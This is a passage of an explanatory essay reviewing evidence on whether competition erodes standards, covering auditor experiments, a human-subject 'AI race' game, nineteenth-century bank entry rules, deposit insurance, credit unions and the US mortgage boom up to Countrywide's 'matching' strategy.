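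Investors in a large company may be too scattered to choose an auditor themselves. *Realigning Auditors' Accountability* (Mayhew, Obermire and Hurley, 2018) reports a later experiment in which an independent third party hired auditors at random, and the auditors were told they were working on the investors' behalf. Audit quality rose, and it rose further when the third party considered their past accuracy when hiring. The first improvement may have come from the change in who did the hiring, the reminder about investors, or both.

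Neither experiment shows whether it matters who pays the auditor. Pensamiento and Valdés tested this in *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, an experiment on audits of suppliers' working practices. Auditors saw imperfect clues about whether a firm had good or bad practices and had to report one or the other. In one version, firms chose and paid their auditors. In another, firms paid auditors they had not chosen, and in a third they did neither. The fee was 60 tokens in all three versions.

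In the first of two studies, auditors gave a favourable report 74% of the time when the firm chose and paid them, 60% when it only paid them and 64% when it did neither. In the second study, the gap was smaller (69%, 64% and 62%) and could have been due to chance before adjusting for differences between the groups. But when the clues pointed to bad practices, auditors chosen by the firm in this study still gave a favourable report 42% of the time, about twice as often as the other auditors. They did not have a higher opinion of the firms that chose them. The leniency appeared mainly among auditors who felt an obligation to the firm.

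Firms that could choose their auditor also looked for leniency. They could see how often each auditor had given favourable reports in earlier rounds. According to Pensamiento and Valdés's *Online Appendix*, the firm with first choice picked the most lenient auditors 65% of the time and the others 34% to 42% of the time. So choice can lower standards even if no auditor changes behaviour, because firms pick the lenient ones more often.

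These results suggest that random assignment mattered more than the central fund in Gujarat. But the laboratory auditors got their information for free, and firms could not offer them a bribe or a lower fee. In Gujarat, proper measurement was expensive, so a randomly assigned auditor might still have skipped it if the factory could have bargained down the fee.

### A race between two AI developers

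In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested whether people take more risks when a rival is ahead. They recruited players online, paired them at random and asked each to act as a company in a technological race. Their main analysis covers 338 players.

In each round, both players chose "Safe" or "Unsafe" at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onwards had a 20% chance of being the last, which gives an expected length of nine rounds. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

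Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out all that player's earnings from the race. A player who always chose Unsafe faced the maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Choosing Unsafe half the time halved the risk. The table gives a player's average earnings from a race in which both players stick to one choice.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Unsafe against a Safe rival |
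|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 5 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 5 | 49 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 5 | 12 |

At a maximum risk of 60%, a player does best by making the same choice they expect from the rival, Safe or Unsafe, even though both players would be better off if both stayed Safe.

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that players would choose Unsafe less often at 90% risk than at 60%, but players chose it about 56% of the time in both groups. Players' attitudes to risk, which the researchers measured with a separate choice between gambles, did not predict their choices either. The researchers later added a group at 10% risk, which chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

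The finding in the paper's title came from a later search through the data. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each extra step behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, which would raise a 50% chance to 57%. This result was barely statistically significant, and was no longer significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, with those further ahead more likely to choose it again.

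The rival's last move was a stronger predictor. If a player who had just chosen Safe otherwise had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe next, a rival's Unsafe choice in the same round would raise that chance to about 65%. But in another analysis, which allowed for some pairs taking more risks than others throughout, the estimate fell by more than half and narrowly missed statistical significance. The experiment gives some support to the idea that people copy a rival's risk-taking, and weaker support to the idea that falling behind makes them take risks. It cannot show that competition caused either pattern, because every player had a rival.

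### What small stakes and short games leave out

The sums in these experiments were too small to matter much. That could make people more honest than they would be at work, because 70 pence may not make up for the discomfort of cheating. It could also make them more reckless, because nobody loses a job or a reputation over a £2 prize. The timing of losses was also unrealistic. Players in the AI race saw their current risk on the screen and learned the outcome within minutes, whereas a mortgage lender in 2004 could go years without learning how risky its loans were.

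A more serious omission is that no player could go out of business. In the AI race, the loser kept the small earnings from each round and faced no risk of a setback. Against a rival who always chose Unsafe, a player could choose Safe once, copy the rival from then on and finish half a step behind with about 17 units on average. At a maximum risk of 90%, that was more than twice what the player would make by choosing Unsafe every round. In a real market, a company that stays slightly behind may lose its customers and investors.

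An experiment in which firms can't exit or grow can detect careful people becoming careless, but not careless firms replacing careful ones. Suppose one firm in ten is careless, all firms start at the same size, and the careless ones grow by 20% a year while the rest don't grow. After ten years, the careless firms have 41% of the market, even though no firm has changed its behaviour. The small average effect that Huber and colleagues found is therefore compatible with a large decline in standards across a market.

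The Gujarat trial took place in a real market, but it did not test this either. Under the new system, the researchers assigned work randomly, in proportion to each audit firm's capacity, so an auditor could not win more work by being lenient. Under the old system, careful auditors may still have had some customers, because Duflo and colleagues found some evidence in related work that a reputation for accuracy brought higher fees. The number of audit firms working for factories in the trial fell from 42 in the first year to 34 in the second, but the published results do not show why firms stopped or whether careful firms were more likely to stop.

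## Natural experiments on bank competition

A prosperous town attracts new banks and also gives existing ones reason to lend more, so comparing towns with many banks to towns with few reveals little about the effects of competition. Carlson and colleagues avoided this problem by using the nineteenth-century capital rule for new national banks.

### The 6,000-inhabitant threshold

The founders of a national bank, meaning one chartered by the federal government, had to put in at least $50,000 of their own money in a town of up to 6,000 people, and at least $100,000 in a larger one. This was a fixed sum, whereas a modern capital requirement is a share of assets. Once open, a bank could borrow as much as depositors would lend it, so the rule limited entry to the market more than it limited risk-taking. About two-thirds of new banks opened with exactly the minimum, which suggests that many founders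 would have put in less if they could.

The latest census determined a town's legal population, so the money required to open a bank could double when a new census came out. Charlotte, North Carolina, had 4,473 inhabitants in 1870 and 7,094 in 1880. After the 1880 census, a national bank already open there did not have to raise more money, but a new competitor needed twice as much as before. Competition was mostly local because each bank could have only one office. Over 95% of the towns in the study had just one or two national banks, so a single newcomer made a big difference.

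Towns that outgrow 6,000 people may differ from towns that don't, so Carlson and colleagues focused on towns close to the threshold. A town of 6,100 should differ little from one of 5,900 except in the cost of opening a bank. They fitted one line to the results for towns below the threshold and another to those above it, then measured the gap between the lines at 6,000. If banks in larger towns simply grew more slowly, the lines would slope but still meet.

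Towns up to 1,000 people above the threshold resembled those up to 1,000 below it in number of banks, railway access and past loan growth, although they were in counties with fewer farms. Carlson and colleagues also repeated the calculation with false thresholds between 4,000 and 8,000, and found a significant drop in new banks only near the real one.

The table shows their published results for the ten years after a census, as Calef, Chzhen and colleagues (2023) reproduced them in *A Comment on "The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability"*.

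| Outcome | Average for the whole sample | Just above 6,000, compared with just below |
|---|---|---|
| New national banks per town | 0.21 | 0.21 to 0.27 fewer |
| Loan growth at existing banks | 27% | 12 to 15 points lower |
| Owners' money per $100 of loans | $59 | $10 to $12 higher |
| Existing banks that failed | 4% | 7 to 9 points lower |
| Farm output per person in the county | $63 | $9 to $12 lower |
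| Manufacturing capital per person in the county | $99 | $23 to $29 lower |

Where it was cheaper to open a bank, existing banks lent more, backed each loan with less of their owners' money and failed more often. They were also more likely to hold a lot of property seized from borrowers.

Lending grew faster in these towns even when no new bank arrived, and Carlson and colleagues found that the difference appeared as soon as the census came out. They infer that existing banks expanded to discourage newcomers. If so, the possibility of a rival can be enough to make a bank take more risk.

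In every version of their study, Carlson and colleagues found that banks with more potential competition failed more often, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The average failure rate was 4%, so the estimated drop of 7 to 9 points is possible only if banks just below the threshold failed much more often than average. The estimate also uses only roughly 900 to 1,100 bank records from towns near the threshold, which would include about 35 to 45 failures at the average rate. A 2018 draft, which used only the 1880 census and failures around the panic of 1893, put the difference at about 1 point. A 2019 version, which used three censuses and a different method, put it at about 5.

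These banks had no deposit insurance, no central bank and little prospect of a bailout. If a bank failed, its shareholders could lose their investment and then owe up to the same amount again. Even so, more competition led to more risk, which is hard to reconcile with the view that competition is dangerous only when the government protects banks. But *Once Upon a Time in the Banking Sector* (2019), the researchers' own summary on Liberty Street Economics, points out that owners could still shift some losses to depositors and other outsiders.

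Counties with the higher entry barrier had safer banks but less farm output and less manufacturing capital per person. The estimated gap in manufacturing capital is about a quarter of the average, which seems large for a rule that affected one town in a county and may be partly due to chance. There was no clear difference in the value of manufactured goods.

### How well the results hold up

Calef and colleagues reran the original code and got the same results, apart from a small discrepancy that they traced to a coding error. They then changed some of the analytical choices. When they left out the highest and lowest 1% of loan growth figures, which removed 72 of 3,077 observations, the estimated effect on lending fell by about 40% and was no longer statistically significant.

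Leaving out extreme figures may remove errors in old records, but it also removes any bank that doubled or tripled its lending to keep rivals away, which is the behaviour the study is meant to detect. The check does show that a small number of banks account for much of the average effect.

Adding controls for growth in local farming and manufacturing reduced the estimated drop in new banks from between 0.21 and 0.26 to between 0.13 and 0.19, and most versions of the estimate lost significance. This is partly because the method then used far fewer towns. When Calef and colleagues fitted curves instead of straight lines in graphs limited to towns of 5,000 to 7,000 people, some of the gaps at the threshold changed direction. Curves fitted to so few towns can bend sharply near the threshold, so these reversals are weaker evidence against the study than they seem. Calef and colleagues concluded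 that the results mostly held up. They did not run the same checks on the failure estimate, which matters most for the argument about risk.

Even if every estimate is right, the study covers only part of the claim that competition pushes careful firms out. It shows existing banks becoming riskier, which is closer to copying careless rivals than to losing customers to them. The balance sheets do not show what interest borrowers paid or how carefully banks checked them, so they cannot establish which of the economic models is right. New banks above the threshold also had to be better funded, so existing banks there may have been responding to the prospect of stronger rivals as well as fewer rivals.

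### Insured banks and their uninsured neighbours

*Stealing Deposits* (Calomiris and Jaremski, 2019) comes closer to testing whether risky firms take business from safer ones. Before 1920, a few American states set up their own deposit insurance. The laws covered only some banks in each state and took effect at different times, so an insured bank could compete with an uninsured one nearby for the same savers.

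An uninsured bank had to be careful, because savers would withdraw their money if they became worried. Deposit insurance removed this pressure, and Calomiris and Jaremski found that insured banks then took more risk and competed aggressively for the deposits of uninsured banks nearby.

Farm prices rose during the First World War, which made loans to farmers look safe. According to a Cato Institute research brief, deposits moved to insured banks most strongly in the counties where the price rises had the biggest effect, and the banks mostly used the money to make new loans. When prices fell in the early 1920s, the insurance systems collapsed and left depositors with losses.

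This is the natural experiment on banks that best fits competitive selection for risk. The riskier banks gained deposits while times were good, and the losses came years later. The experiment also shows that a guarantee savers believe in can help risky banks grow, even if it turns out to be worthless.

The uninsured banks, however, may have been careful only because their depositors forced them to be, and they might have behaved like their neighbours if they had been insured. The states that adopted insurance may also have done so because their banks were already in trouble. Comparing insured and uninsured banks within the same state reduces that problem but may not remove it, since the laws covered only particular kinds of bank.

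### Credit unions and car loans

A more recent American rule change let researchers compare how different kinds of lender respond to the same new competitor. Credit unions are non-profit lenders owned by their members, who might work for the same employer or live in the same town. Most can take deposits only from members, but those that mainly serve people on low incomes can also take them from outsiders. In 2012, after revising the income test, the federal regulator wrote to 1,003 credit unions that might qualify, offering them this low-income status, and more than 900 accepted within a year.

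The credit unions had not timed the change to suit local conditions, and many had not known they qualified. Those that gained the new status attracted more deposits and lent more, mainly for cars. *The Effects of Competition in Consumer Credit Markets* (Gissler, Ramcharan and colleagues, 2020) studied how their growth affected other lenders.

In a 2019 version of the study, Gissler and colleagues compared banks that faced some of the largest increases in competition with banks that faced some of the smallest. By the end of 2015, the first group's lending was about 4.3% lower than it would otherwise have been. These banks shifted towards business loans, which depend more on knowing the customer and which credit unions could make only in limited amounts. Their profits rose and became steadier.

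Low demand for loans could instead explain the weakness in bank lending, because the credit unions that qualified tended to be in poorer areas. But credit unions were lending more, and bank lending had not been falling before the new competition arrived. The effect was also weaker for banks farther away, as one would expect if local competition caused it.

Lenders that were neither banks nor credit unions, such as finance companies, responded differently by making more car loans. Both they and the credit unions shifted towards riskier borrowers, and more loans then went bad. In an earlier draft, Gissler and colleagues estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in competition raised new car loans to the riskiest quarter of borrowers by 2.2% at these companies and 1.2% at credit unions, with no clear change for safer borrowers.

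Gissler and colleagues conclude that competition can move risk to lenders that bank supervisors do not watch. This resembles leakage, except that the cause was a new competitor rather than a stricter rule for banks. The finding doesn't show that supervision kept the banks careful, because credit unions have a federal regulator too, and they also lent to riskier people. Banks had another line of business to move into, while a company that only makes car loans had to defend its market or shrink. Some of the new lending may have been worthwhile, because it gave people with poor credit records a chance to buy a car.

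More banks failed where competition from credit unions increased, but the link was clear only in states with high corporate taxes. Credit unions are exempt from most taxes, so they had a larger cost advantage there. A bank that failed because of this advantage may have been careful or careless, so counting failures is a poor way to find out whether competition hurts careful firms unless researchers also know how each firm behaved before it failed.

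### When weak banks leave

Competition can also remove the banks most likely to fail in a crisis. In *Branch Banking, Bank Competition, and Financial Stability*, Carlson and Mitchener (2005) studied American national banks in the 1920s and 1930s, when only some states allowed banks to open branches. Earlier research on the Great Depression had found that states that allowed branches had lower bank failure rates, even though banks with branches were more likely to fail than other banks.

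Carlson and Mitchener argue that a state that allows branches can have a lower bank failure rate even if banks with branches fail more often than others, because branches increase competition, which forces weak banks out. Suppose a state without branches has 70 strong banks and 30 weak ones, and 10% of the strong banks and 40% of the weak ones fail in a crisis. The state loses 19 of its 100 banks. In a similar state that allows branches, 20 of the weak banks have already closed or sold up, and there are 10 banks with branches, 20% of which fail. If the remaining strong and weak banks fail at the same rates as in the first state, the second state loses 2 of its 10 banks with branches and 11 of its 80 others. That is 13 of 90 banks, or about 14%.

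Carlson and colleagues summarise research finding that banks facing a large competitor with business in many places either became more efficient or left the market. Competition drove out the weaker firms, which is the opposite of Gresham's dynamic. But the weaker firms were not necessarily careless, because a bank can lend cautiously and still be too small, badly run, or dependent on customers who all grow the same crop.

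The result contrasts with the one from the 6,000-inhabitant threshold, although the country had no federal deposit insurance until 1934. The kind of competitor may explain the difference. In the nineteenth century, a small-town bank faced the threat of another small local bank, which it could try to keep out by lending more. Extra lending was less likely to deter a large bank with branches across the state, so cutting costs or selling the bank may have made more sense.

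Branches also let a bank spread its loans over many places, which can make the bank safer for reasons unrelated to competition. This makes later reforms hard to interpret too. Carlson and colleagues cite one study that found the banking system became safer after states relaxed their limits on branches, and another that found banks took more risk.

### Why the average effect is close to zero

In a 2016 meta-analysis, Zigraiova and Havranek converted estimates from many studies of bank competition and financial stability to a common scale and averaged them. The average effect was negligible. Bandaranayake, Das and Reed later replicated the work and reached the same conclusion.

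A negligible average effect could mean that competition hardly matters anywhere, or that large effects cancel out. Suppose competition raises the chance of bank failure by 6 percentage points in a third of markets, where owners can easily shift losses to others, and lowers it by 3 points in the rest, where it mainly removes badly run banks. The average effect is zero, but a regulator who assumed that competition had no effect would be wrong in every market.

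Opposite effects can also cancel out within a single study. If risk first falls and then rises as banks enter a market, as in Martinez-Miera and Repullo's model, a researcher who fits a straight line to data from both stages may find no effect. Competition will also look safer than it is if new banks avoid places where banks are failing, and more dangerous than it is if they are drawn to places where lending is booming.

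Testing whether effects differ in this way requires comparing places where owners can shift losses with places where they can't. Calomiris and Jaremski come closest, because they studied insured and uninsured banks that operated side by side. The threshold study shows that the effect does not require insurance, but not how it would change if owners bore all the losses.

Researchers may also miss an effect of competition if they look only at banks. After credit unions began competing for deposits, nearby banks' earnings became steadier, which would count as an improvement in stability, but bad loans increased at credit unions and finance companies.

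## Loan records from the US mortgage boom

Mortgage records cover some of the risk that studies of banks miss. Under a 1975 law, most mortgage lenders in American metropolitan areas, including those that aren't banks, must report the applications they receive and what they decide. Researchers can therefore see how lenders behaved during the boom of the 2000s without judging them by which ones later failed.

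### From broker to investor

Most subprime loans passed through several firms. *The Preemption Effect* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2010) reports that lenders securitised about 59% of subprime loans in 2003 and over 80% in 2006.

| Firm | What it did | What it lost if the borrower defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Broker | Found the borrower and prepared the application | Nothing, once it had its fee |
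| Lender | Approved the loan and paid out the money | The unpaid debt until it sold the loan, and then only what it owed under any promise to buy back faulty loans |
| Securitiser | Bought loans, bundled them and sold claims on them | Losses on loans it had not yet sold and on any claims it kept |
| Investor | Bought claims on the borrowers' payments | Most of the loss, with holders of the riskiest claims paying first |

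The lender knew most about the borrower when it made the loan. Later, the company that collected the monthly payments was the first to know if they stopped. *Competition and Crisis in Mortgage Securitization* (Simkovic, 2013) points out that investors knew less than either but bore much of the risk. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies the government had created to buy mortgages, instead kept the default risk themselves by guaranteeing investors against it. They also mostly securitised safer loans.

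### What established lenders did when new ones arrived

In *Credit Booms and Lending Standards* (2009), Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven studied more than 50 million loan applications from 387 metropolitan areas between 2000 and 2006. They measured lending standards by the share of applications that lenders refused and by the size of loans relative to borrowers' incomes.

A falling refusal rate can also mean that better borrowers are applying. To check this, the researchers used almost 5 million decisions from 2000 to estimate how an applicant's income, loan size and other characteristics affected the chance of refusal. They then predicted how many applications lenders would have refused in later years under their 2000 standards. The main results held up, but the predictions were rough because the records contain no credit scores.

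Subprime lenders refused about half of their applicants on average. Their refusal rate was about 3 percentage points lower where the number of competing lenders rose by about 65%. It was also lower where applications or house prices grew quickly, but it was 4 points lower only where applications grew to about three and a half times their original number. The link with applications fits Dell'Ariccia and Marquez's model, in which a surge of new borrowers makes screening less worthwhile. Among lenders to people with good credit, the number of competitors made no clear difference to the refusal rate.

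Established subprime lenders also refused fewer people when newcomers took a larger share of applications, as expected if careful firms copy their rivals. Established lenders to people with good credit did the same, but to a lesser degree. When Dell'Ariccia and colleagues pooled the two groups, however, established lenders refused more people after newcomers arrived. The researchers suggest that rejected applicants had more places to try, which left every lender with worse applicants. The pooled figure may also be misleading, because subprime lenders refuse far more people than other lenders do, so the average refusal rate rises whenever they handle a larger share of applications.

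The newcomers weren't necessarily careless. They paid 2.7% for their funds, compared with 2.9% for established lenders, so they could afford to charge a little less. An established lender might have relaxed its standards to keep up with a rival that was merely cheaper.

### A ruling that freed only some lenders

From 1999, several states passed laws against predatory lending. These typically required lenders to consider whether a borrower could repay, and limited fees and penalties for early repayment. In January 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal regulator of national banks, exempted those banks and their subsidiaries from most of these laws. Independent mortgage companies, brokers and state-chartered banks still had to follow them, as Di Maggio and Kermani explain in their work on the ruling's economic effects.

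Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar (2019), in *Partial deregulation and competition*, studied how both groups responded. The figures here come from an earlier draft, *Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom* (2015), which covered nearly 7 million securitised loans.

National banks used their new freedom to put penalties for early repayment in more of their loans. In states with predatory-lending laws, the share of their loans with such a penalty rose by about 14 percentage points more than at other lenders, when about 30% of all loans had one. These penalties discourage borrowers from switching to a cheaper loan, which makes other risky features more profitable. The estimated change in borrowers' credit scores depends heavily on the method. The average score of national banks' customers fell by 41 points compared with other lenders' customers in the same states, but by only about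 10 points once the comparison also took account of states without predatory-lending laws.

The other lenders' response says more about competition, because the ruling changed nothing about what they were allowed to do. It only changed what their rivals could offer. In counties where national banks had made a larger share of loans in 2003, these lenders began to offer more loans with risky features that the state laws did not restrict:

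- Interest-only loans, on which the borrower at first repays none of the debt, rose by about 5 percentage points.
- Adjustable-rate loans rose by about 6 points.
- Loans with deferred amortisation, on which the debt can grow or a large final payment falls due, also rose by about 6 points.

Little changed in counties where national banks were weak. The other lenders also did not increase early-repayment penalties, which the state laws did restrict. In counties where national banks were strong, the other lenders' riskier loans later had a default rate about 5 percentage points higher. The 2019 version singles out deferred amortisation and adds that lenders attracted borrowers to these loans with low introductory interest rates.

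This comes close to a direct test of competitive pressure. Low interest rates and eager investors affected lenders all over the country. An explanation other than competition would need a cause that began in early 2004 and affected lenders the ruling did not exempt from state laws, mainly in states with predatory-lending laws and in counties where national banks were strong. Before the ruling, lending by this group had followed similar trends in states with and without those laws.

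However, national banks did not choose their counties at random. They tended to be strong in places with fewer people and more room to build. Di Maggio and colleagues got similar results when they compared counties with similar populations and finances, and when they measured competition by how concentrated bank deposits were.

House prices are harder to rule out as an explanation. If extra lending by national banks pushed up local prices, risky loans would have looked safer to every local lender, and other lenders might have relaxed their standards for that reason rather than for fear of losing customers. The researchers found similar results when they compared areas with similar price changes between 2006 and 2008, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

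At least one lender, the large subprime firm New Century, warned investors in its annual report for 2004 that it might lose market share to exempt rivals. But New Century was not a particularly careful lender. Fannie Mae stopped buying its loans in March 2007, which by Simkovic's account effectively put it out of business. Like the uninsured banks in Calomiris and Jaremski's study, some of these lenders may have been careful only where someone forced them to be. The mortgage study shows that they took more risk within the law when rivals gained an advantage, but it doesn't show that they had been careful by choice.

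### Defaults after the ruling

In a University of North Carolina study, Ding and colleagues examined whether the ruling led to more defaults at national banks themselves. They followed about 1.1 million securitised loans from December 2006 to December 2008 and counted those that fell at least 90 days behind.

Before the ruling, fixed-rate refinancing loans from national banks had 35% lower odds of falling behind in states with strong predatory-lending laws than in other states. For loans made after the ruling, the odds were only 14% lower. Some of that change could reflect worsening conditions in the states with strong laws, so the researchers adjusted for the change at independent mortgage companies, which still had to obey those laws. After the adjustment, the increase in the odds was 20%.

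For adjustable-rate refinancing loans, the same calculation gave an increase of about 1% for loans made in 2004 and none for later ones. Home-purchase loans performed no worse than the market trend. State laws mostly restricted refinancing, which could explain why home-purchase loans did not change, but it does not explain why adjustable-rate refinancing loans changed so little.

The calculation assumes that independent companies would have behaved the same way without the ruling. If they also took more risk to keep up, as Di Maggio and colleagues found, adjusting for their loans removes part of the ruling's effect from the estimate. A small estimate could therefore mean either that the ruling mattered little or that independent companies responded strongly to it. The study also left out loans that ended in refinancing or foreclosure before December 2006.

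In states with predatory-lending laws, the share of high-cost loans made by lenders exempt from those laws rose from 16% in 2004 to 46% in 2007. Much of that rise may have causes other than exempt lenders taking business from restrained ones. National banks bought independent lenders, and JPMorgan Chase and HSBC switched to national charters, so some loans moved into the exempt group without any customer changing lender. Subprime lenders had also begun to collapse by 2007, which would have changed the shares too.

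### Competitive counties and unstable house prices

When house prices are likely to swing widely, a lender can gamble by making larger loans. If prices rise, it earns more interest and borrowers can sell or refinance, but if prices fall, the deposit insurer may bear some of the loss. The franchise-value models imply that banks with many rivals should find this gamble more attractive.

Feng (2018), in *Bank Competition, Risk Taking, and their Consequences*, tested this with loans made between 2000 and 2005. House prices swing more where hills or water limit building, so Feng used local geography to identify places where lenders could have expected large swings. Where Feng's measure of price swings was one standard deviation higher, approval rates rose by an extra 1.5 percentage points in the most competitive counties, about twice as much as in the most concentrated ones. Loan-to-income ratios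 followed the same pattern.

Local and regional banks responded to local competition, but banks that lent in many states did not, presumably because any one county mattered little to their overall profits.

Borrowers may have needed larger loans where prices had risen most, and competitive counties may have differed in other ways, so Feng also compared banks lending in the same county. In counties where building was difficult, banks that did most of their business in competitive markets increased loan-to-income ratios more than banks that usually had few rivals. This makes local prices a less likely explanation.

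During the crisis, foreclosures were more common where land was scarce, but only in competitive counties. Bank failures followed a similar pattern, though banks can fail for reasons unrelated to mortgages. Feng's results show that banks with more rivals reacted more strongly when a particular gamble became available, but not that competition lowered standards everywhere.

### When buyers of loans lose their power

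Lenders also answered to the firms that bought their loans. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac set national rules for the loans they bought, made lenders buy back faulty ones, and sometimes stopped dealing with a lender. They bought such a large share of mortgages that losing them as customers usually put a lender out of business.

This threat worked only if the lender could not get funding elsewhere. In the late 1990s, Fannie Mae discovered fraud at a lender called First Beneficial and stopped doing business with it. First Beneficial kept getting funding through Ginnie Mae, a government agency, for several years because Fannie Mae had not told other firms about the fraud.

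Simkovic argues that private securitisers weakened this discipline across the whole market from 2004. To get enough loans, they checked smaller samples and accepted many loans that broke their own rules. Lenders often resubmitted rejected loans in new bundles. The ordinary loans that lenders typically sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac fell from 62% of new mortgage lending in 2003 to 33% in 2006.

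Meanwhile, lending became more concentrated nationally, even as large chains brought more competition to individual towns. By 2004, the ten largest lenders made over half of all mortgages, so a securitiser that offended one of them could lose a large supply of loans. Simkovic attributes the fall in standards to this loss of competition among the biggest suppliers of loans, combined with growing competition among the buyers.

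The timing fits, and in the Comptroller's annual surveys for 2005 to 2007, bank examiners reported that banks relaxing their standards did so primarily because of competition. But a national trend over a few years is weak evidence of cause. Investors' demand for high-yielding securities could have both attracted new securitisers and encouraged lenders to make riskier loans. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would also have lost market share if borrowers had wanted more of the kinds of loans that the two companies did not usually buy.

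Simkovic also points to two earlier American attempts at competitive securitisation, one of farm mortgages in the 1880s and one of city mortgages in the 1920s. Both collapsed after loan quality fell. However, the farm-mortgage business was also barely regulated, so its failure does not show that competition was to blame.

### The contrary evidence

Akins, Li and colleagues (2016) reached a different conclusion in *Bank Competition and Financial Stability: Evidence from the Financial Crisis*. They treated the crisis as a shock and compared how well banks facing more or less competition withstood it. Where competition was weaker, lenders had approved more mortgage applications and more banks failed. They warn that studies of deregulation may measure a temporary disruption, as untested banks enter the market and established ones adjust, even if more competition helps in the long run.

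That could reconcile some of the results. Dell'Ariccia and colleagues studied changes within metropolitan areas, and Di Maggio and colleagues studied a sudden advantage for one group of lenders. A market may become riskier when new rivals arrive and safer once the weakest firms have gone. But this does not explain Feng's findings, which come from comparing counties that had long been competitive with counties that had long been concentrated.

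Approval rates can also mislead, because they can be lower where lending is much worse. Suppose a careful bank with no rivals receives 100 applications, 80 from good borrowers and 20 from bad ones. It approves only the good borrowers, so its approval rate is 80%. In another town, competing lax lenders advertise heavily and attract 100 more bad borrowers. They approve all 80 good borrowers and half of the 120 bad ones, so their approval rate is only 70%, even though 60 of their 140 loans go to bad borrowers.

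This does not explain why more banks failed where competition was weaker. But counts of bank failures leave out independent mortgage companies, which may have made the riskiest loans in competitive markets, much as finance companies made the riskiest car loans.

As with branch banking, deregulation can also make banks safer by giving them new places to lend. *Deregulation, Market Structure, and the Demise of Old-School Banking* (Bisetti, Karolyi and Lewellen, 2019) separated the effect of these new opportunities from that of competition in earlier changes to state banking rules. It found that competition itself cut banks' profits and led them to take more risk. Studies that combine the two effects could therefore find that deregulation made banks either safer or riskier.

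### Other explanations of the boom

Cheap and plentiful credit is the main rival explanation for the fall in lending standards. Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven found in a 2008 draft that low interest rates amplified the fall, and that standards fell more in areas where lenders sold more of their loans. Capital rules may have added to investors' demand for mortgage securities, because banks could hold less capital against highly rated ones than against the mortgages themselves.

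These forces were national, so they cannot alone explain why standards fell further in some places than others. They could still have been necessary, because a lender under pressure from rivals can make more risky loans only if someone will fund them.

Another possibility is that lending standards mattered less than speculation on house prices. Feng cites Palmer's estimate that changes in local house prices caused over half of subprime defaults during the crisis. Bhardwaj and Sengupta, whom Simkovic cites, found that subprime borrowers' credit scores improved from 2004 to 2006, and argued that later defaults may have come from falling prices. Simkovic replies that several economists had already warned that houses were overpriced, and that making loans which depended on further price rises was itself a relaxation of standards. But that does not show whether lenders relaxed them because of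 competition or because they shared their customers' optimism.

Housing policy probably contributed too. Di Maggio and colleagues cite research by Agarwal and others which found that banks lent about 5% more around examinations under the Community Reinvestment Act, and that these loans defaulted more often. Simkovic argues that government targets for affordable housing played at most a limited role, and notes that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac stayed more careful than their private rivals. Di Maggio and Kermani describe the 2004 ruling as an effort to increase home ownership, so housing policy may itself have created the competitive pressure that other lenders then faced.

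### How much competition explains

None of these studies estimates how much of the nationwide fall in standards came from competition. Di Maggio and colleagues attribute about 10% of the increase in features such as early-repayment penalties to the direct effect of freeing national banks. That figure excludes the response of other lenders, but it also measures the effect of deregulation rather than of competition alone. Dell'Ariccia and colleagues' estimates suggest that competition mattered about as much as rapid growth in applications or house prices, at least among subprime lenders. Competition, credit and house prices probably reinforced one another as they rose, so it may not be possible to separate their effects precisely.

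The evidence that lenders took more risk under competitive pressure is stronger than the evidence that careful lenders lost business. The clearest loss of market share was at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. They were more careful than their private rivals, but they bought loans instead of making them, and they also lowered their own standards. No study here follows lenders that were careful at the start of the boom to see what happened to them. The application records identify each lender, so researchers could rank lenders by how strict they were in 2000, adjust for mergers, and check whether the strictest had lost market share by 2006.

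## What official inquiries found inside lenders

Loan records can show that a lender relaxed its standards after rivals gained an advantage, but not who made that decision or who argued against it. In June 2001, Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told a Senate committee that experienced loan officers know most bad loans are made in the last stages of a boom, but cannot tell when the boom will end (Greenspan, 2001, *Condition of the U.S. banking system*). They can lend less and presumably lose market share, or keep lending and hope that borrowers repay before conditions worsen. Greenspan said competitive pressure had usually led them to keep lending.

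Greenspan also explained why cautious employees lost the argument. Banks rewarded managers for growth and market share, and credit-risk specialists had trouble measuring the danger they warned about. Supervisors, too, found criticism hard to justify while borrowers kept paying. He hoped better measurement would help.

During the boom, managers at the subprime lender New Century learned that borrowers who took a second loan in place of a down payment were four times as likely as others to fall behind. *The Mortgage Machine*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report, recounts that a department head called the numbers "pretty compelling" and asked for ideas. New Century then made more of these loans. The commission also found that the president of New Century's lending subsidiary cut the internal auditors' budget, complaining that they were trying to "dictate business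 practices".

### Countrywide and its rivals' terms

Countrywide, a California company, made 7% of new US mortgages in 2001 and 14% in early 2005, according to American Banker's *Countrywide Delays 30% Share Goal*. It had aimed to reach 30% by 2008, but in 2005 it moved the deadline to 2010, partly because interest rates had stayed low. It had expected rates to rise and the industry to consolidate, which would have let it buy competitors, according to the Los Angeles Times's *Countrywide Eases Target for Growth*.

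In 2009 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, charged three former Countrywide executives with fraud. Its enforcement director, Robert Khuzami, described a "matching" strategy in *Statement at News Conference Announcing Fraud Charges Against Former Countrywide Executives* (2009). Countrywide would offer any loan that a competitor offered, even if the loan broke Countrywide's own written guidelines.

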